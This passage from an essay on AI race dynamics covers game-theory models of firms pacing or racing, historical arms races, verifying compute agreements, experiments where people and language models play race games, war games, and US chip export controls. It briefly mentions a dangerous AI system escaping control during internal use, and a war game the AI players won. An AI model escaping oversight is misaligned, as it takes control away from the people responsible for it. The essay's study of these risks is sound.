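- Firms that are level with each other race until they reach safety, and then both move at speed *g*. If they are already beyond safety, they pause, unless they are so far beyond it that waiting would cost too much.

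If a firm stops holding back, its rival starts racing too, so the firm can't pull ahead. It must therefore choose between both firms holding back and both racing.

A year of racing raises a firm's profit at a rate *α*, and a year of racing by its rival lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. If both race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*. If both pace, it grows at *g*(*α* − *β*). The difference is what the firms gain by racing, and in exchange they accept the hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes. Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing if

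effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The hazard may rise as the firms move further beyond safety. The effective hazard is the constant rate that would reduce the value of an endless race by as much as the actual hazard does.

Suppose safety advances at 60% of the firms' top speed, *α* is 25% and *β* is 15%. Profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 6% if both pace, so pacing is better once the effective hazard reaches 4% a year.

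That comparison assumes that the rival will pace too. If the rival races no matter what, a firm that moves at speed *g* has no profit growth at all (0.6 × 25% − 15%), while a firm that races still gets 10%. Racing is then the best reply unless the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 10% here. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities as follows:

| Effective hazard | Lasting outcomes |
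|---|---|
| Below 4% a year | Racing only |
| From 4% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing only |

In the middle range the firms are in a coordination game, and neither firm can get out of a race just by slowing down. In one of the paper's examples, the leader slows down to let its rival catch up, but the rival keeps racing afterwards. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

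Firms in this model hold back only when the danger is high. At a constant hazard of 3% a year, they would still race, even though the chance of a disaster within ten years is 26%. They consider only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to others.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 5%, because firms that move no faster than safety research give up less growth. More patient firms are also more willing to pace, since the danger in a race is often greatest in later years.

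The firms also have to start pacing before their capabilities get too far ahead of safety. Suppose the hazard is 6% a year whenever capabilities exceed safety, and the firms discount the future at 15% a year. By the paper's formulas, two firms with equal capabilities will pause if safety can catch up within about 1.8 years. If it would take longer, they race forever, although they would have paced if their capabilities had started level with safety. At a hazard of 10%, they will wait up to about 3.9 years.

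The pacing strategy is more forgiving than the permanent retaliation in the RAND model, because the follower stops racing once it has caught up. Fudenberg and Koh find that threatening to race forever supports permanent pacing under the same condition as the pacing strategy. In the example, neither strategy can make firms pace permanently if the hazard is below 4%.

### Capabilities hidden until deployment

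AI companies usually have internal models that outsiders haven't seen. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers a case in which a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys the new system. During that time, the firm can race while its rival, unaware of this, continues to pace. In the paper's example, a year of hidden racing gives the firm a lead worth almost five months of racing. The firm keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

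Below the lower cutoff, firms won't pace however short the delay is, and above the upper cutoff they can pace however long it is. In between, there is a longest delay that pacing can survive. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 15%, it is:

| Hazard once capabilities are beyond safety | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 4.2% a year | 4.5 months |
| 5% | 1.9 years |
| 6% | 4.1 years |
| 10% or more | No limit |

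Firms that barely prefer pacing need to see each other's work almost immediately, while firms that fear disaster more can tolerate considerable secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay in seeing each other's progress by letting in an "embedded evaluator", such as the research organisation METR, to track it. The model may understate the need for such monitoring because it treats a system as harmless until the firm deploys it, but a dangerous system could also escape control while the firm is still using it internally.

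### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, the other model by Fudenberg and Koh, stopping is permanent, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. Firms that can immediately see each other stop go no further than the point where the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from advancing alone. For example, if advancing alone for another year would raise a firm's profit by 8%, the firms go no further than a hazard of 8% a year.

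At that point, either firm can stop first without a treaty or a threat, because it knows the other will then have no reason to continue.

If it takes time to notice that a firm has stopped, the firm that stops first loses profit as its rival progresses, and the rival can still cause a disaster. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and both may race until disaster strikes. In one example, this can happen when a stop goes unnoticed for more than 15 years on average. If the delay is shorter, both firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second and may wait a while before stopping.

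The 15-year limit assumes a very dangerous technology, with a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing. It also assumes that each firm is sure the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops.

The next table uses the same technology and gives each firm only an 8.3% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The payoffs are multiples of current yearly profit, calculated from the paper's formulas:

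| Average time before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | 3 years | 1 year | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on an agreed date | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Ignore the date and stop only after seeing that the rival has | 1.46 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Stop first, when the rival is waiting for proof | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Race forever against a rival that does the same | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

With a delay of three years, two willing firms can stop together on an agreed date, because waiting for proof would mean racing through three more dangerous years on average. With a delay of one year, waiting for proof is worth more than keeping the agreement (1.65 against 1.51). Both firms would wait, and neither would stop first, because stopping first is worth less than racing forever (1.07 against 1.18), so every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a delay of six months, stopping first is worth more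 than racing forever, and restraint becomes possible again.

Better monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement before the monitoring is good enough to replace it. Even with the six-month delay, the probability that two willing firms race forever can be as high as 90%, because each waits for the other to stop. They can avoid this by agreeing beforehand which will stop first.

This problem affects only firms that deeply distrust each other. In the example, faster detection does no harm once each firm thinks there is at least a 12% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If both put that chance below about 5%, they race no matter how fast detection is. With a less dangerous technology, joint stopping would be worth less compared with racing, and the firms would need more trust.

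### Seeing how close a rival is, and seeing what it does

In both papers, firms can hold back only if they have information about each other. But Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain when this happens.

Their model adds luck to Armstrong's and has two states, whose performance corresponds to the teams' scores. A state with performance *k*<sub>1</sub> beats one with performance *k*<sub>2</sub> with probability

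*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*mk*<sub>2</sub></sup>)

Here *m* is decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 2, a 65% chance if *m* is 6, and an 88% chance if *m* is 20. Armstrong's model is the limit as *m* approaches infinity.

As in Armstrong's model, public knowledge of capabilities reassures a clear leader but makes close rivals more reckless. The effect on close rivals is stronger when *m* is high, because a small sacrifice of safety is then likely to decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a case in which the states are bitter rivals. In that case, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6.

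A state in this model can't observe and respond to its rival's choice of safety level, so it can use its rival's capability only to judge how close the race is. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm can see whether its rival has slowed down or stopped, and can do the same. The results are therefore compatible. News that a rival is close can lead a government to take more risks, while news that the rival is keeping an agreement gives the government a reason to keep it too.

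An inspector would ideally report only whether each side is staying within the agreed limit. Some information about capabilities would still have to be shared, because in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a firm that is behind has to know when it has caught up. But rivals can agree on a common limit without publishing how their systems work or how far below the limit they are.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with historical races. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, showing the United States that its rival was close behind or even ahead. President Eisenhower had not prioritised speed, but he then pushed the delayed American satellite programme forward, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months after Sputnik. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race with its rivals. These cases fit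 the theory but can't test it, because they differ in many other ways.

### Two races against rivals that were not racing

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, began as a race against Germany. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Hitler would get the bomb before anyone else. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter urging an American programme. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941, and it cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year.

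Germany had already dropped out by the time most of this work began. The essay *Are you really in a race?* explains that in June 1942, six months before American scientists produced the first nuclear chain reaction, Hitler decided against a major bomb programme. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also couldn't guarantee that one would not ignite the atmosphere.

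According to the essay, the American effort may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, though this is speculative because nobody knows what the United States or the Soviet Union would have done otherwise. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its project, but few scientists left Los Alamos. Good information about a rival may have little effect once a project has its own staff, budget and purpose.

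The second mistake concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred of them by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most of the American bomber force in a surprise attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". In June 1961, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had four. The United States had about 40 at the time and more than 1,000 by 1965.

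Emery-Xu and colleagues think Khrushchev hoped to convince the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. But he couldn't show them missiles he didn't have, and the Americans responded to the supposed gap by building faster. *Are you really in a race?* estimates that the scare brought the build-up forward by about five years.

Correcting the mistake also caused trouble. In October 1961, an American official revealed in a speech that the United States knew there was no missile gap. Soviet leaders took this as a deliberate humiliation, and nine days later they tested the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. A government that has been bluffing may see accurate information about its weakness as a threat.

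The United States has also underestimated a rival. It expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but the first Soviet test came four years after the war. These cases show that before a government commits to a sprint, it can gain a lot from finding out whether its rival is holding back, though they don't justify always assuming that it is.

A rival may also doubt restraint that is real. President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the United States destroyed its weapons. The Soviet Union nevertheless assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, it broke the treaty itself and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

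### What inspectors can check today

For AI, researchers have concentrated on verifying how developers use their chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that developers declare their computing truthfully and that nobody is doing large amounts of computing in secret. If inspectors failed at either task, a race could go on undetected.

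For data centres that inspectors know about, one method of verification is compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that a developer could prove it had not trained a model above some limit by accounting for everything its chips did. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the declared jobs add up to only 6 million, the missing 1.2 million chip-hours are enough to keep more than 1,600 chips busy all month. The developer would not have to reveal the models themselves, so rivals would get evidence of compliance while learning little about the developer's capabilities.

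Inspectors would still have to verify the declarations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a coded fingerprint and the time of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared jobs match the record. The device would not help inspectors find undeclared data centres.

Another option is to limit how fast chips can communicate. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, so an agreement could allow fast connections only within groups of, say, 128 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this one of the most effective options if countries need verification soon, because it is feasible with existing technology. But it could hinder permitted work, such as running models that process images or video,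 and it would become less useful if developers learned to train models over slow connections.

Software can also look for signs of training runs in data such as power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that such software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even with cooperative operators, if 10 out of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag about 50 harmless jobs along with the real training runs.

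Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Countries could start using these human sources with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The technical layers need much more research and testing, and developers could probably still get around them.

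Hidden data centres are harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI has used public sources and satellite images to locate the data centres housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. That search covered only large sites. Epoch AI has also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

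Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because these sites need large and unusual cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips looks much more like an ordinary building, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner who tried could hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

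Whether this is good enough depends on the limit that countries choose. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four cap the size of a training run, at levels from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would then need about 80,000 chips for a year, and a site of that size is hard to hide. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> would need only about 320 chips for three months, far too few to detect by satellite. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given capability, so a limit that is easy to enforce today will gradually allow more dangerous systems.

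New chips are easier to control than those already sold. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and would then need to search only for the existing stock.

Even perfect control of chips would not measure capabilities directly. A company could stay within a computing limit and still pull ahead by finding a better training method, which only someone with access to its research would notice. Rivals that only slightly prefer pacing must also detect such a lead quickly. In the earlier example with a hazard of 4.2% a year, pacing could continue only if the detection delay was no longer than 4.5 months. A three-month training run at a hidden site, followed by two months of private testing, would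 exceed that limit.

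## How people and language models behave in experimental races

Most of the formal models so far assume that players work out their best reply. Real decision-makers may misjudge a risk, copy a rival or panic when they fall behind. Researchers can't rerun a real AI race to see how often this happens, so they have put ordinary people, language models and former officials into simulated races.

### A race for two pounds

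In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338 of them, 44% of whom were South African. Each participant represented a technology company racing against another participant's company.

In every round, both players choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more points immediately. If only one player chooses it, that player gets 2.4 points and the other gets 0.6. Each then sees what the other chose and who is ahead. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player whose company is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth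 £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of the company's choices that were Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that chose Unsafe half the time has a 30% chance of a setback. Different groups faced maximums of 10%, 60% and 90%.

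The table gives the points a player can expect if both players stick to one choice throughout, followed by what participants did from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

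At 10%, players limited to these two strategies are in a deadlock. At 60% and 90%, they are in a coordination game. At 60%, a player should play safe only if it thinks the other is more than 68% likely to play safe. At 90%, that threshold falls to 3%. Theory therefore predicts much more restraint at 90% than at 60%, but participants behaved almost identically at both levels.

Players' ability to switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race may partly explain the result. In a nine-round race against somebody who is always safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that choice has only a 10% chance of causing a setback, and it raises the expected payoff from 59 to 99. But switching can't explain the whole result. When the researchers added strategies that copy the opponent's last move, the only equilibrium at 90% was to start safe and then copy,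 which keeps both players safe throughout. At 60%, the equilibria still had both players choosing Unsafe from the start.

Participants chose Unsafe about eight percentage points more often when the risk was 10% than when it was higher. This is weak evidence that risk restrains people, because the researchers added the 10% risk group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% risk group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

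The stakes were also tiny, and a player could escape the danger by finishing second, whereas in Tan's model a country that loses the race still suffers the catastrophe. So the experiment can test whether people hold back to protect their own winnings, but not whether they would hold back to prevent a disaster for everybody.

### What the players reacted to

Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. People who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race, contrary to the second prediction the researchers had registered in advance. The first, that a 90% risk would produce more safety than a 60% one, also failed. The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, so the ones they found need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

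The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their opponents' moves. In one analysis, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent made a safe move had about a 70% chance after the opponent made an unsafe one. The effect is less certain in the regression that the researchers planned beforehand, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others in general. That estimate is less than half the size of the one in the comparable later analysis, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. Players who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

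If people copy each other, restraint can spread as well as recklessness, and the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* relies on this. But people in the experiment often opened with unsafe moves, which left little restraint to copy.

The evidence that players who fall behind choose Unsafe more often is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, a player who was a full step behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, with the chance rising from 50% to about 57%. This result is barely significant, and not significant if the analysis leaves out first-round choices. After a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated chance of choosing it again was higher for leaders than for laggards. Position had no clear effect when all situations were combined.

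A player gets ahead in this game only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, so the leaders include many habitual risk-takers. That could hide any tendency for players to take more risks because they fear falling behind. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving one randomly chosen player a head start. Without that test, the experiment offers only modest support for the prediction by Roussel and colleagues that laggards race in situations where frontrunners would pause.

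### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Four of the seven are small, cheap versions, although the paper's title refers to them as frontier models.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5 nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4 nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The next table shows how five of the models responded to risk. The first row comes from the simulated evolution of strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han used as their theoretical benchmark, in which players copy whatever earns the most:

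| Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People, from the second round | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Neither people nor any of these language models show the predicted collapse at 90%. The evolutionary model fits the human data best when players copy success about 200 times less strongly than in the prediction above, which makes their behaviour much more random.

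The Gemini models responded to risk more strongly than people did, but they still chose Unsafe more than half the time when the risk was 90%. Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, and its overall Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also rarely chose Unsafe at 60% risk. This policy is the most profitable at every risk level for two identical players who stick to one choice. Opus 5 played only against itself, so the result can't show how it would treat a less cooperative rival.

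GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its choices depended much less on the opponent's last move. In a statistical model that predicted choices, that move carried 7% of the weight for GPT-5.4 nano and 48% for people. Pham and colleagues also sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People followed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two and 95% of those by GPT-5 nano fell into three. A simulation that used copies of one model in place of human leaders would therefore leave out much of the variety in how people race.

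Instructions affected the models' choices more than anything else. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often. People's measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played.

In races with three, four and five players, the researchers tested only the two GPT models. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither GPT model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players grew, although Armstrong's model would usually predict such an increase. But each figure comes from only 30 races, and adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt.

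GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. When the prompt included a risk-seeking executive, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal occurred because reckless players had moved into the lead, a problem that also complicates the human data.

A model can also make sensible-looking moves without understanding the race. The researchers tested this on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Its choices also changed with the story around the game. It never chose Unsafe when the story was about technology, but chose it up to a third of the time in other stories with identical payoffs. The seven other models may well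 understand the game better, but anyone interpreting their choices as strategy would first have to run the same checks.

### From one kind of game to another

*GT-HarmBench* varies the game itself, whereas the race experiments vary the risk within a single game. It contains 1,535 short scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks, and most are prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts or games of chicken. In one prisoner's dilemma, the model plays a defence minister who must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

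Fifteen models played against copies of themselves. The table shows how often some of them made the choice that was best for both sides together:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |

The averages loosely fit the theory. The models held back most in chicken, where a clash is the worst outcome for both sides, but the scoring is also more lenient there because it often accepts outcomes in which one side gives way. In theory, the difference between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt should be much larger than the ten points observed.

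Gemini 3 Flash came closest to what game theory predicts, rarely cooperating when betrayal had the higher payoff and usually cooperating when it didn't. Five of the fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, instead cooperated less often in the stag hunt, where they had more to gain from cooperating. These models may have responded more to how dangerous or immoral an action sounded than to its payoff.

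Wording had a large effect here too. When the researchers removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish equilibrium 91% of the time on average. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories also reduced cooperation. A ministry asking a model for advice on an arms-control treaty could therefore get different advice depending on whether it only described the situation in words or also included a payoff table.

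The researchers also tested remedies by adding a paragraph to the prompt. A trusted mediator who recommends an action to each side helped most, raising the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62%. Promises and binding contracts backfired in chicken, where clashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with promises and 38% with contracts. Once a model learned that the other side would give way, it often pressed ahead. Evidence that a rival will hold back helps in a stag hunt, but in chicken it encourages a player to exploit the rival. The prompt simply stated that the mediator was trustworthy, whereas rival governments would have to find a trustworthy mediator.

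### War games

Tabletop exercises offer much richer choices than Safe and Unsafe. In *Intelligence Rising*, typically four teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and AI developers. In 2024, the game's developers reported that technology companies in the game generally ended up racing, and that they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The game's developers also concluded that problems such as misinformation and bias would appear well before the most powerful systems, and that AI could develop along very different paths.

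The military attacks resemble the sabotage that Katzke and Futerman expect from a losing state. But a game can't independently confirm a prediction that its designers already had in mind. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The decision to block exports is evidence of how such people might behave, but the higher odds of an invasion are the moderator's judgement.

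Assigned roles can also determine the result. A participant in two sessions of another AI exercise described opposite endings. In the first, the American government was unusually competent and worried about catastrophe. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had those qualities instead, and the AI systems won easily. The participant thought China had much less leverage than the United States, which is a plausible reason for the difference. But the AI player's goals were also drawn at random, so two sessions aren't enough to tell whether the difference came from leverage or chance.

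Even a well-designed exercise may exaggerate how readily governments act. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, warns that war games give players an unrealistically strong bias toward action, and that players' backgrounds and referees' judgements are hard to control for. A team with an afternoon to play through several years is unlikely to choose to wait. The website sees more value in how and why players reach their decisions, which the players can explain in a discussion afterwards.

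RAND describes its Day After AGI series as exercises in which participants act as the senior officials of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a crisis caused by AI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that in one scenario, Two Moonshots, the participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

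The RAND model of the race predicts this, but it leaves out government procedure. Predd and colleagues note that the aggressive options in the exercise would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures, which give other officials a chance to ask whether the first-mover advantage is real.

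## Chips: how far ahead to stay, and whether to build alone

In the Paris war game, the American team blocked all chip exports to China within an hour. The real American government has spent years on the same decision and has reversed itself several times. Chips matter both to how far ahead a government chooses to stay and to whether it builds alone, because compute strongly affects the capability gap and chips are easier to withhold than ideas. Better training methods spread through publications and staff who change jobs, while a chip can be in only one data centre at a time and very few factories can make it.

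Companies in several countries contribute to each AI chip. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the processor using specialised, largely American software. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, while American and Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make almost all advanced AI processors. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data to the processor fast enough to avoid leaving it idle. A packaging plant then joins the memory and the processor. A country that wants to build competitive chips alone has to master all of these steps.

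### A fixed distance or the largest possible lead

A country that leads in chips can stay a fixed distance ahead and keep selling to its rival, or it can seek the largest possible lead. In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser announced that the United States was switching from the first approach to the second. According to *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), the government had followed a "sliding scale" that required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For technologies as fundamental as advanced logic and memory chips, Sullivan said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

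The difference between the two policies grows over time. Suppose the best chip doubles in speed every two years, and each doubling is a generation. A government that stays two generations ahead always lets its rival buy chips a quarter as fast as the best. If it instead freezes the limit at today's level, the rival's chips are a quarter as fast now, an eighth as fast in two years and a thirty-second as fast in six. Under a frozen limit, the lead grows without any further decision, but only if the rival can't make better chips itself. Controls on chips therefore also require controls on chipmaking equipment.

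Sullivan called computing a "force multiplier" for the rest of technology and described a competitor that was determined to overtake the United States and had almost unlimited resources to do so. Recent sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, which suggested to him that export controls, besides preventing sales, might wear down a rival's forces over time. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, called Sullivan's speech a "transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

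The older policy has advantages that Sullivan did not mention in his speech. Sales to China pay for research at American companies, and a customer that relies on American chips has less reason to develop its own. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* adds that a presence in the Chinese market helps the United States see what is happening there. It favours a clearer sliding scale based on performance, with safeguards for the most advanced chips.

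### Four years of controls

Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put the new policy into effect. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set out licence requirements for exporting advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them. The equipment rules covered factories in China making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, or flash storage with at least 128 layers. Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial", so the Bureau would normally refuse a licence. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories produce chips.

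Any fixed limit gives companies a reason to design products that fall just below it, and Nvidia made several such chips for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in 2023 by also counting a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In December 2024, the Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more foreign-made goods. The Congressional Research Service reports that the December rules restricted items including high-bandwidth memory and more types of equipment, and that 140 Chinese organisations were among those that now needed licences.

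China could still get chips through other countries. In January 2025, a few days before Biden left office, the Bureau issued the AI diffusion rule, which regulated chip sales to the whole world. It exempted 18 close partners. Sales to most other countries would need a licence, with a limit on the total compute each company could send there. The Bureau would normally refuse licences for sales to China, Russia and North Korea.

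The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The administration also changed its mind about individual chips. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In August it approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In a text published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith argues for tighter controls and points out that the H20's fast memory makes it useful for running AI models on a large scale.

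In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into force in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Chinese customers may receive at most half as many units of each product as American customers have received.

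The rule sets its ceiling as a fixed number and covers only chips that were on sale in the United States in January 2026. Although it looks like a return to the fixed distance, with China one step behind, the gap between what China can buy and the best American chip will grow again unless the Bureau keeps raising the ceiling.

The government collects 25% of the value of these chips as an import tariff when they arrive from Taiwan for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) says this may be illegal because the Constitution bans taxes on exports and the export control law bans fees for licences. Nvidia has little reason to sue, since it could lose the licences if it won. The tariff would raise $2.5 billion on $10 billion of chips, so the government has a financial reason to prefer allowing sales to keeping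 a longer lead.

### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company can train a model on rented chips, for example in a data centre in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that chips for a company with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever the company operates. But a foreign data centre could still own the chips and rent them out.

The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,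 Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, though companies with American parents are exempt if they report the transactions. And it formally repeals the diffusion rule.

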